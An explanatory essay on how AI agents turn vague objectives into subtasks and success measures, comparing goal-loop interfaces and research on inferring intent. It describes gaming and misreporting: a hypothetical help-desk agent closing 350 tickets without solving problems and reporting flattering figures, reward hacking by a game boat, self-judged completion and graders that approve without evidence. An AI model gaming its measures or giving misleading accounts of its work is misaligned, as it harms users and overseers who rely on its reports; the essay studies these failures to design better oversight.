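# Goal specification for AI systems: whether a system can derive its own subtasks and metrics from an objective

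## What it means for a system to derive subtasks and measures

Goal specification, as Street (2024) describes it in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, means defining people's abstract and possibly ambiguous goals formally enough for an AI system to achieve them. For a long time, a system's designers did this by writing the goal in mathematics or code before the system ran. Users of recent systems mostly type a sentence, and the system has to work out which subtasks to do, what to check, and when to stop. The sentence may not make clear what the user wants. Street's example, "Help me file my tax return", could come from someone looking for a tax adviser, someone halfway through a self-assessment form, or someone who wants to learn how filing works.

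From here on, "objective" means the high-level statement the user gives, and "intent" means what the user wants, including whatever the objective leaves out. A subtask is a smaller piece of work that a person or system takes on, expecting it to serve the objective. A measure is any number, test or list of criteria for judging progress or success.

### The help desk

Suppose a software company's head of customer support tells an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps with tools) to "make our help desk better". The agent has access to the company's ticket system, where each ticket records one customer's request.

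The agent might set itself subtasks such as sorting incoming tickets by urgency, drafting replies for staff to send, or tracking down a fault in the password-reset page that keeps causing complaints. To judge its success, it might use the time to first reply, the number of tickets closed, the number of problems solved, or customer satisfaction scores. A sensible manager could defend any of these measures. Here are fictional figures for the week before the agent started and for one week of its work.

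| | Week before | Week with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median time to first reply | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Tickets closed | 800 | 950 |
| Problems solved | 700 | 600 |
| Satisfaction, among the few who answered the survey | 4.1 out of 5 | 4.2 out of 5 |

The share of tickets closed rose from 80% to 95%, while the share of problems solved fell from 70% to 60%. If every solved ticket also counts as closed, the agent closed 350 tickets without solving the customer's problem, compared with 100 the week before. A summary based on reply times and closures would have accurate figures but mislead the head of support.

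The figure of 600 is also the hardest to get. The ticket system logs closures automatically but cannot record whether a customer can now log in, so in this example somebody telephoned all thousand customers to find out. An agent that uses whichever numbers are easiest to get will use the other figures.

The choice of measure also affects the choice of subtasks. Suppose the password fault accounts for 200 tickets a week. If the agent fixes it, only 800 tickets arrive the following week, so the number closed falls by at least 150, to no more than 800. Judged by tickets closed, the fix looks like a failure, even though it is the most useful thing the agent could do.

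### Three operations

Deriving subtasks and measures from an objective involves three operations that are easy to confuse: finding steps that cause a given result, defining what would count as that result, and choosing something observable that tracks it.

To find steps, the agent needs to know what causes what. For example, a standard reply lets it close a ticket, and a patch to the reset page stops the complaints. The agent can test beliefs like these by trying them. What counts as "better", however, depends on what the company wants. The ticket system doesn't show whether the desk should prefer quick replies or thorough ones, whether the ten largest customers matter more than the rest, or whether hiding the contact form is an improvement if it halves the number of tickets. Even after the agent has settled on "problems solved", it still needs something it can observe, such as the number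 of customers who send no second ticket within fourteen days. That number includes customers who gave up as well as those whose problem went away.

Success at finding steps does not show that a system can perform the other two operations, because a planner takes its target as given. The same planner finds standard replies when its target is closures and finds the patch when its target is solved problems. An agent that raises closures from 800 to 950 has shown that it can find steps, whether or not closures were the right measure to raise. The operations are somewhat connected, since anyone who knows help desks well also knows how easily staff can inflate closures, and so has a better chance of choosing a good measure. Philosophers have long disputed whether enough knowledge of means would also lead to the right ends.

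A recent experiment in mathematics shows how far AI agents can go in finding their own steps when people handle the rest. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. They told one agent to lead and to divide the work among 999 helpers. Beyond that, the agents had no guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves.

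This is planning on a very large scale, but people had already specified the result, which was proofs of those 60 statements. Lean also provided a measure that almost matches that result, because a proof that passes its checker is valid, whereas no comparable tool exists for help desks.

Much of the standard evidence on agents has the same limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score. It warns that most jobs are messier and have success criteria no algorithm can score. It also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A long time horizon is therefore good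 evidence that an agent can find the steps to a given goal, but much weaker evidence that it can choose what to aim for.

### How an agent works, and what a reward does

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no agreed definition. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. It is easier to describe how an agent works. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that supplies tools and runs a loop. METR calls this software a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model the user's instruction and a record of everything so far. The model produces text that requests an action, such as "open ticket 4,112" or "run this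 test". The scaffold carries out the action, adds the outcome to the record and passes the instruction and updated record back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs that the work is finished, or when the loop reaches a limit on time or cost.

The subtasks and measures an agent sets are mostly text, such as a to-do list, a plan, or a short program that counts closed tickets. A measure is self-chosen if the model chose or wrote it. The same loop also produces the judgement that the work is finished.

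Developers also use measures earlier, when they train the model. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, and a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

If the reward is 1 for every ticket closed, the week before the agent scores 800 and the agent's week scores 950, so training would favour whatever the agent did. Each of the 350 closures that helped nobody earns as much as each of the 600 that solved a problem. If the rule instead adds 1 for each problem solved and subtracts 1 for each ticket closed without a solution, the earlier week scores 700 − 100 = 600 and the agent's week scores 600 − 350 = 250, so training would discourage what the agent did. The second rule is clearly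 closer to the intent, but using it requires those thousand telephone calls every week.

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the intent and can differ from it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) argues that machine learning designers typically have to use proxies, because they must write down a mathematical objective and can rarely capture everything they want in one. Some proxies are very good. For example, predicting the next word of a text turned out to be a powerful proxy for giving a sensible response. In chess, the measure hardly differs from the intent, because the goal is to win and a win can be measured directly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) notes that tasks beyond games often lack such a simple signal, and that a reward function may contain bugs or omit details its designer never thought of.

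Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designer wanted it to track. Rudner and Toner call this "specification gaming" and give the example of a boat in a racing video game. Training rewarded the boat for points, and it learned to circle in a harbour collecting them, repeatedly catching fire, without finishing the race. They also describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for each piece of litter it brought. The dolphin stored litter in a corner of the pool and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, applies to the dolphin, the boat and the help desk.

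An agent's choice of measure affects its work even when training is not changing its parameters. If it chooses closures, that measure determines which drafts it keeps and when it stops.

### What the user wants, what someone writes down, and what happens

Kenton and colleagues use "specification" for everything through which a designer tells a system what to do. For a reinforcement-learning system, that includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. They borrow a distinction between the ideal specification and the design specification that Ortega and Maini of the AI company DeepMind drew in 2018. The full scheme also includes the revealed specification. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind describes the ideal specification as the wishes, the design specification as the blueprint and the revealed specification as the behaviour.

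Rudner and Toner illustrate the scheme with a robot and a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The designer might write an expression that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The behaviour is what the robot then does. The expression has no term for breakage, so a robot could score well and still crack the mug when setting it down.

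For the help desk, the ideal is roughly that customers' problems are solved soon and customers do not have to write twice. The written specification begins as five words, and the resulting behaviour is 950 closures and 600 solutions. Who writes the specification has changed since 2018. In the mug case a designer writes all of it, whereas here the user writes one line and the agent writes nearly everything under it, including the measure.

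Users' instructions are often incomplete. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users also don't always have a complete objective in mind. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants changed their minds partway through an agent's run and differed over what was "good enough".

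When the outcome disappoints, it can be hard to tell which gap is responsible. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course by the poet W. H. Auden in a fun and engaging way. The model first produced an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests. After a complaint, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, a failure to specify or a weakness in the AI. The tests look like the model's failure, since Mollick had asked for fun, but it is harder to tell which of the three explains the bells.

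### Why the question became practical

Until recently, most users had little need to care how an agent judged its own work, because they were watching it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which the median work step of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the most extreme steps were long, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A user who checks every minute can reject bad work immediately, so the user's judgment serves as the measure.

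That check weakens as runs get longer. By November 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) had reported that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system and that 1,000 agents finished one in about eight days. Mollick gave the same model a broader objective: "launch a business to make me money", with at least $20,000 a year in income and no more than 20 minutes a month of the owner's time. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick's instruction did not mention customers, and he stopped the business at a demonstration partly because he worried that it would take their money without giving them something of quality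 in return.

Deriving subtasks and measures involves both capability and fidelity. Capability is whether a system, given only an objective, can produce workable subtasks and measures. Fidelity is whether they match the intent behind the objective. The two require different evidence. If a help-desk agent produces a sensible plan and a weekly chart, the plan and chart are enough to show that it is capable. To find out whether the chart tracks what the head of support wanted, someone has to ask the head of support or call customers.

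## How users hand an objective to an agent, and who defines success

During 2026 several developers gave their agents a dedicated command for long jobs. The user types an objective once, and the agent works through many steps without further prompting. These commands look much alike on screen, and in nearly all of them the user writes the objective. They differ mainly in who writes the measure of success, who applies it to the work, and who may stop the work. These differences affect whether anyone would notice the 350 empty closures at the help desk.

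### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima shared publicly in 2023, is a Python script that calls a language model in a loop. The user supplies an objective and one initial task. On each pass, the script carries out a task, writes follow-up tasks based on the result, and reorders the task list. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes these three steps as separate agents running on the same kind of model. The script saves each result in a database so that later tasks can draw on it. The loop ends when the list is empty or when it reaches another stop condition.

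An empty task list is an odd definition of success because the model writes the list. The list runs out when the model stops adding tasks, whether or not the user has what they wanted, and it can keep growing long after the user would have been satisfied. The prompts mention the objective throughout, but none of the three steps checks the accumulated results against it. Given the objective "make our help desk better", BabyAGI could complete a long list of reports on ticketing software without anyone examining the help desk's actual tickets.

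AutoGPT, another open-source framework from that period, had the same basic design but more components for splitting up goals and calling outside services. Belcic and Stryker consider BabyAGI better suited to learning and experimentation than to production use.

### Codex Goals

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Normally, a developer gives it a task, reads the result and types the next task. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to the command-line version on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the command as a loop that runs until Codex judges the goal complete or the budget runs out. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported general availability on 21 May.

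In Codex, the user types `/goal` followed by a sentence or a paragraph. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses that text as both its starting prompt and its completion criteria, so the user writes the objective and the measure together. Codex stores the text with the thread, the record of one working session. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces older messages with a summary. According to a reading of the source code that CSDN, a Chinese developer site, published in May 2026, Codex keeps the goal in a database outside the conversation and inserts it again at the start of each round, so a poor summary cannot erase it.

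A round of work, or turn, ends when the model stops requesting actions. Codex then checks that the goal is still active and within budget, that no other work is pending and that the user has not typed anything. If all these conditions hold, it automatically starts another turn by sending the same model a hidden message containing the objective, the remaining budget and instructions for continuing.

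Most of that message concerns how to tell whether the work is finished. The model has to derive concrete requirements from the objective, name the evidence that would prove each one, and inspect the current files, test results or program output. Weak or indirect evidence counts as failure. The model must not substitute a narrower solution because it is more likely to pass the tests, and the audit must "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

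These instructions address real failures, but they are given to the same model that did the work. OpenAI says in its guide to Goals that a model's belief that it is probably done is not enough. Yet according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", so it still relies on its own judgment. This is a small concern when a benchmark produces a numerical result, but a larger one when the objective is loose, because the model then helps define success by deriving the requirements, as well as judging whether it has met them.

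The user can set a budget in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. When the budget runs out, the system marks the goal as budget-limited and tells the model to start no new work, summarise what it achieved and name the next step. OpenAI's guide states that reaching the budget does not count as completing the goal.

The guide lets the model start a goal when explicitly asked to, and mark a goal complete. The user or the system controls pausing, resuming, clearing and budget limits. Both CSDN and 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, describe a later change to the source code that also lets the model mark a goal "blocked". CSDN's copy of the instructions permits this only after the same obstacle has stopped progress for three consecutive turns, not merely because the work is difficult or slow or because clarification would help.

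OpenAI calls a goal a "completion contract", and its guide lists six parts that the strongest goals usually define. In its main example, a developer wants 95% of requests to an online shop's checkout page to finish within 120 milliseconds.

| Part of the goal | What it settles | Checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | 95% of requests take less than 120 ms |
| Verification surface | What will prove it | The checkout benchmark |
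| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests still pass |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's data and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Record each change, its benchmark result and the best next experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | The benchmark cannot run, or no valid approach remains |

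This goal requires a checkout time under 120 milliseconds with passing tests, so an improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't meet it. The tests matter as much as the time target, since an agent could make the checkout very fast by leaving out some of what the checkout is supposed to do.

OpenAI's guide warns users against goals that don't make clear when the work is done. Its example, "Make this better", is almost word for word what the head of support typed. But the guide says that a user who knows the task but cannot write a good goal can describe the work in plain language, have Codex draft a goal, and then tighten the success condition, the evidence and the constraints before starting. Codex can also interview the user first. A user can therefore still bring Codex a vague objective and have it propose what counts as success.

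Some jobs have no natural threshold for success. OpenAI describes asking Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on training neural networks to offset financial risk. The paper did not supply the random seeds, training data or saved networks, so nobody could repeat its experiments exactly. The user asked for the strongest reproduction the materials allowed, with a final report separating reproduced mechanics, approximate results, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. Codex rebuilt the pricing model, matched a reference price and trained replacement networks, producing a partial and approximate reproduction. The user set the report's categories, and Codex decided which claims belonged in each.

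### Claude Outcomes

Outcomes, Anthropic's equivalent for developers who run agents on its servers, was still in beta in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a description of the product they want and, in a separate document, a required rubric that lists the criteria for grading it. Anthropic asks for criteria that a grader can check, such as whether a data file has a price column with numbers in it, and advises against criteria like "The data looks good".

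When the working agent finishes a draft, the service starts a grader in a separate context window, so the grader does not see the worker's conversation. The grader scores each criterion independently and explains what failed. The service passes the explanation to the worker, which revises the draft. By default this can happen three times, and the developer can raise the limit to 20.

Each evaluation ends in one of five states, none of which the worker can assign to its own work. "Satisfied" ends the job, and "needs revision" starts another round. "Max iterations reached" ends the loop even though the work does not yet meet the rubric. "Failed" means the rubric does not fit the product, for instance because it contradicts the description. "Interrupted" means the user stepped in.

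A worked example from Anthropic shows how much the rubric's wording matters. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked an agent for a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The description listed seven topics. The rubric set a specific standard for each and required the grader to open every cited page and search it for the quoted words.

The first draft met five of the seven standards. It discussed the fees utilities charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and it cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, where the rubric required EVgo's own annual or quarterly report. The revision met six. It still failed the standard on EVgo's losses because it cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the US securities regulator. On the next attempt the agent cited an acceptable filing, and the grader passed the brief after about 13 minutes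 in total.

That last revision gave the brief a better source for EVgo's $126.7 million loss but did not change the figure. Whether the better source justified another round depends on what the reader needs the brief for, and none of the seven standards addresses that.

Nowicki and Bhat report that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires them to produce evidence. A grader told to check that a brief "covers demand charges" can pass a paragraph on the subject without opening a source, whereas one told to find a price per kilowatt has to look for it. They also advise developers to anticipate shortcuts. For example, their rubric bars the grader from accepting a copy of a cited page on another site, because the writer could otherwise replace a dead link with a scraped copy.

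Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over ordinary looped prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement gives no sample size, model or task set, and the 10-point figure is the best result, not the average. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison agents had the rubric. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from telling the agent what good work looks like, which doesn't require a grader.

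### What the grader can see

The case for grading in a separate context is that an agent checking its own work still has its own account of that work in its context. Nowicki and Bhat argue that a writer given the rubric will report a pass whenever it believes it passed, without rechecking the source and noticing that a quotation it remembered is slightly wrong. A grader given only the rubric and the finished brief has to open the source to check the quotation. It also never sees the writer's reasons for taking a shortcut, so they can't persuade it.

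Using a separate grader does not correct errors in the rubric. If the head of support asked for an agent that closes 95% of tickets within the week, a careful grader would count 950 closures out of 1,000 and correctly pass the work under that rubric, but this would not help the 350 customers.

A grader can also share the writer's blind spots. In Nowicki and Bhat's example, both run on the same model with the same tools. The grader recognised the press release, which shows that a model can catch a mistake in work by another copy of itself, but the rubric had named press releases as unacceptable. Both copies would probably miss an error that the rubric does not mention and that the model does not recognise as an error.

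In Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, the user types a completion condition after `/goal`. After each turn, a small, fast model separate from the working agent returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. According to the Claude Code documentation, this evaluator reads the conversation but cannot open files or run commands. Anthropic therefore tells users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test run whose result appears in the transcript.

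Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a similar judge that receives even less information, only the goal and roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's latest reply. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes optional "gates" to compensate for this, which are commands that must succeed before the judge runs. If a test suite used as a gate fails, Hermes sends the failure output back to the agent without having a model decide whether the failure matters.

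| Interface | Who writes the measure | Who applies it | What the judge of the work sees | What can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI | Nobody; a task list stands in for it | The script | Whether tasks remain | An empty list or a stop condition |
| Codex Goals | The user, sometimes from Codex's draft | The working model | The session, files and tools | The model's "complete" or "blocked", the budget, the user |
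| Claude Outcomes | The developer, sometimes from Claude's draft | A separate grader | The rubric, the product and tools | The grader's verdict, the iteration limit, the user |
| Claude Code `/goal` | The user | A separate small model | The condition and the conversation | "Met" or "impossible", some errors, the user |
| Hermes `/goal` | The user, sometimes from a model's draft | Gates, then a judge model | Command results, then mainly the latest reply | The judge's verdict, repeated gate failures, a 20-turn limit, the user |

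In Codex, the model that does the work also judges it, so it sees the most of the work but is the least independent judge. The Outcomes grader doesn't see the history of the work, but it has tools to inspect the product. Nobody has published a comparison of these designs on the same tasks, so any choice between them still relies on reasoning rather than comparative results.

### Who should write the measure

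Some designers want a person to set the measure of success before the agent starts work. According to a write-up on Claude quoted in Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering*, when the user defines success, the model doesn't have to decide what is "good enough" and end the loop early. The write-up's example is to get a home page's score on the testing tool Lighthouse to 90 or above, stopping after five tries. A person can read this condition beforehand and rerun the test afterwards to check whether the agent met it. The test doesn't settle whether a page that scores 90 is a good home page, but everyone can see that a person chose that standard.

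Many users cannot write the condition. Liu and colleagues found that opening instructions often leave out requirements, and users may not yet have formed some of their preferences. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems described at human–computer interaction venues between 2016 and 2026, and distinguishes three reasons why a request leaves a detail open.

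The user may not care about a detail the objective leaves out, in which case any reasonable choice will do. The head of support might feel this way about the greeting at the top of a reply. The user may also have a definite preference but not have stated it, perhaps that the ten largest customers come first. Or the user may have no preference yet but would reject some options on seeing them. The head of support may never have considered whether the desk should hide its contact form, and still object strongly once an agent hides it.

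A system can use a default for a detail that the user doesn't care about. When the user has an answer in mind, the system can propose an interpretation for correction or ask a clarifying question. When no answer exists, the user can't state a completion condition in advance. Ram and colleagues found that systems for such users mostly produce candidates and let the user react. Typed goals are a small part of the range of ways to specify what the user wants. Other systems in the review take an existing document as an example, infer the aim from what the user is doing, or record the user performing the task.

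The review is limited evidence about commercial agents. It covers writing, coding, design and similar open-ended work, and excludes systems for monitoring or operational control. It classifies how published systems treat intent but does not measure which approach gives people what they wanted.

Still, it supports letting the system propose the measure, as does the companies' own advice. For developers without a rubric, Anthropic suggests showing Claude a good example of the product, asking what makes it good and turning the analysis into criteria. It reports that this often works better than starting from nothing, but gives no figures. Hermes can expand one line into a contract covering the outcome, verification, constraints, boundaries and stopping point, which the user can then tighten.

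When the model drafts a goal and the user tightens it, the model has more influence over the result because the user is working on what the draft already contains. If an agent proposes "close 95% of tickets within a day", the head of support may raise the figure to 97% and never think of counting solved problems. Ram and colleagues make the same point about systems that offer options: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." They also warn of "induced" intents, in which people who keep accepting a system's proposals start to see them as their own. Few of the systems they reviewed record who contributed what. The fields that CSDN lists for a stored Codex goal include its text, status, budget and usage, but none shows who wrote which clause. An auditor reading the goal later could check whether the agent met the threshold, but could not tell from that record whether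 the user had chosen it.

Users also change their minds during a run, as participants did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Newer interfaces allow for this to some extent. A Codex user can edit an active goal, and the software then prompts the model to drop work that served only the old version. Hermes has a command that adds criteria mid-run, so someone who asked for a bug fix can later require a test for it. These interfaces mostly lack a way to mark part of a goal as tentative. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguish a preference the user is trying out from a firm commitment. They suggest that a system might respond to a tentative preference with a preview and act only on a firm one.

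OpenAI has also tested a design in which the agent would supply some of the objectives. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report about a "Persistent mode" for Codex, which was unreleased when the report appeared in August. In that mode, the agent would use what it knew about the user to create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions, and would keep working until someone explicitly put it "to sleep".

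## How a system works out what the user left unsaid

An objective such as "Make our help desk better" leaves nearly everything open. An agent can fill the gaps with its own defaults or try to infer what the user wants. Research on inferring intent treats the stated objective as evidence of that intent. It may be the best evidence available, but the system should weigh it together with the user's behavior, the circumstances in which they wrote the objective, and their answers to its questions.

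### Learning a goal from what a person does

The older form of this idea is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning directly to give machines the right goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of getting the person coffee. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method expects the person to behave efficiently, and someone who makes coffee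 as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask what the steam button does, but the method doesn't account for either.

Their alternative is a two-player game, also called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both act and see each other's actions. They share one reward function, which depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities for the values θ might take. Because they share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is specified as a separate goal.

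In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the robot, they will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot will then infer that they want staples and make 90, worth 45.9, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. More generally, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. A cooperative person therefore makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person acting alone does so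 only when θ is exactly 0.5.

People who know that a system is learning from them have reason to behave differently, and a system that ignores this will misread them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after expert demonstrations.

Solving such games takes a lot of computation. The 2016 paper reduces the problem to planning by a single decision-maker under uncertainty, which is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Its method can solve larger games and doesn't need to assume that the person behaves rationally. The games it solved were still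 far smaller than the problem posed by a request like "make our help desk better", for which nobody can list the possible values of θ.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a written reward function. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the setting they had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer expects only grass, dirt and the target, and writes a reward for those. If the robot then encounters lava, it may drive in if it follows the reward literally, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

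Their method asks which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one. Each possible true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The probability of w, given the written reward and the designer's setting, is

P(w | written reward, setting) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

φ describes what the robot would do in the designer's setting if it followed the written reward, for example how many squares of grass and dirt it would cross. w·φ is the score of that behaviour if w is what the designer really wants, and a w that gives the behaviour a high score becomes more probable. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At zero the written reward carries no information, and at high values it carries a lot. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a w that gives every behaviour a high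 score gains no advantage. P(w) is the prior.

Two candidates for the true reward might both give 10 points for the target and small penalties for grass and distance, but differ on lava, with one giving it a weight of 0 and the other −50. The designer's setting contains no lava, so every route through it scores the same under both. The exponential and Z(w) are therefore the same for both candidates, and the written reward doesn't change their relative probability. The designer never had occasion to think about lava, so the written reward's weight of 0 for lava gives no information about it.

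The robot still has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava scores 10 under the first candidate and −40 under the second, while a detour scores 8 under both. A robot that maximises its average score takes the detour if the candidates are equally likely, because the shortcut then averages −15. If the prior gives a 99% probability that lava is harmless, the shortcut averages 9.5 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot maximise its lowest score across a sample of plausible rewards, so it takes the detour as long as the sample contains the second candidate.

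They tested this on small grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the written reward used the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot's inference was harder because it had to reason from routes planned using the classifier's labels instead of the raw numbers.

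A second version of the test is closer to the help desk example. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training but disagree in the test, where one of them gives similar readings for lava and the target. Similarly, if staff have always closed a ticket only after solving the problem, a manager who asks for more closures has given no evidence about whether closed tickets or solved problems matter. Once an agent can close tickets with a standard reply, closures can rise without more problems being solved. An agent reasoning in this way would treat both readings as possible and either prefer work that does well on both, such as fixing the password page, or ask.

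Designers can also give the system more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each of these rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward. The head of support might find it easier to describe good support on a Monday and good support during an outage than to write one definition of "better" that covers both.

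The method has a serious drawback. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings. Acting on the right one is worth +10 to the user, acting on the wrong one is worth −10, and a question costs 1 in time and annoyance. Let p be the probability the system gives to the more likely reading. If it acts at once, the expected payoff is

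10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Suppose a system gains 10 points for doing what the user wants, loses 10 for doing something else, and loses 1 for asking first. If the probability that it has understood the user correctly is p, acting without asking scores 20p − 10 on average. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it then acts correctly and scores 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is therefore better when p is below 0.95. A system that is 90% sure should still ask, because acting immediately scores 8 on average and asking scores 9.

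Asking the question removes a 1 − p chance of losing 20 points, the difference between the right result and the wrong one. The threshold is 1 − c/d, where c is the number of points lost by asking and d is that difference, so it rises as the difference grows.

| Situation | The system should ask unless it is at least this sure |
|---|---|
| The original example | 95% |
| A wrong reading is worth 0 instead of −10 | 90% |
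| A wrong reading is worth −1,000 | 99.9% |
| The question costs 5 | 75% |
| The user's answer is right only nine times in ten | 85% |

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this calculation. The value of a question is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. In the example, when p is 0.8, those payoffs are 10 and 6, so the question is worth 4 before subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking.

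This rule is narrower than some design guidance. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, recommends that an agent clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". By that standard, a system that is 97% sure should still ask, because it could get the outcome wrong. In the example, however, asking would prevent an average loss of 0.6 and add a loss of 1.

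The calculation also assumes that the user knows the answer, that someone has put the payoffs on one scale, and that p is accurate. A system that reports 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will act and earn 6 on average, when asking would have earned 9. The most demanding assumption is that the system already has the right readings on its list. A help-desk agent may be 96% sure that "better" means faster and not cheaper, yet never have considered that it means solving more problems, and under this calculation it would go ahead without asking.

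Inverse reward design has a similar requirement. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the space of true rewards only has to be one over which a system can set a prior and then compute an approximate posterior. This is fairly easy for a map with four kinds of terrain but very hard when the objective is an English sentence.

### Things that people think go without saying

A system can look for readings missing from the list by considering why people leave things out. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) study requirements that users omit because they assume any plan will meet them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to walk across the river and through the city centre. The tourist doesn't mention wanting to see the sights because every route they can imagine passes them. But the agent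 knows about the metro, so it can choose a route that misses the sights entirely.

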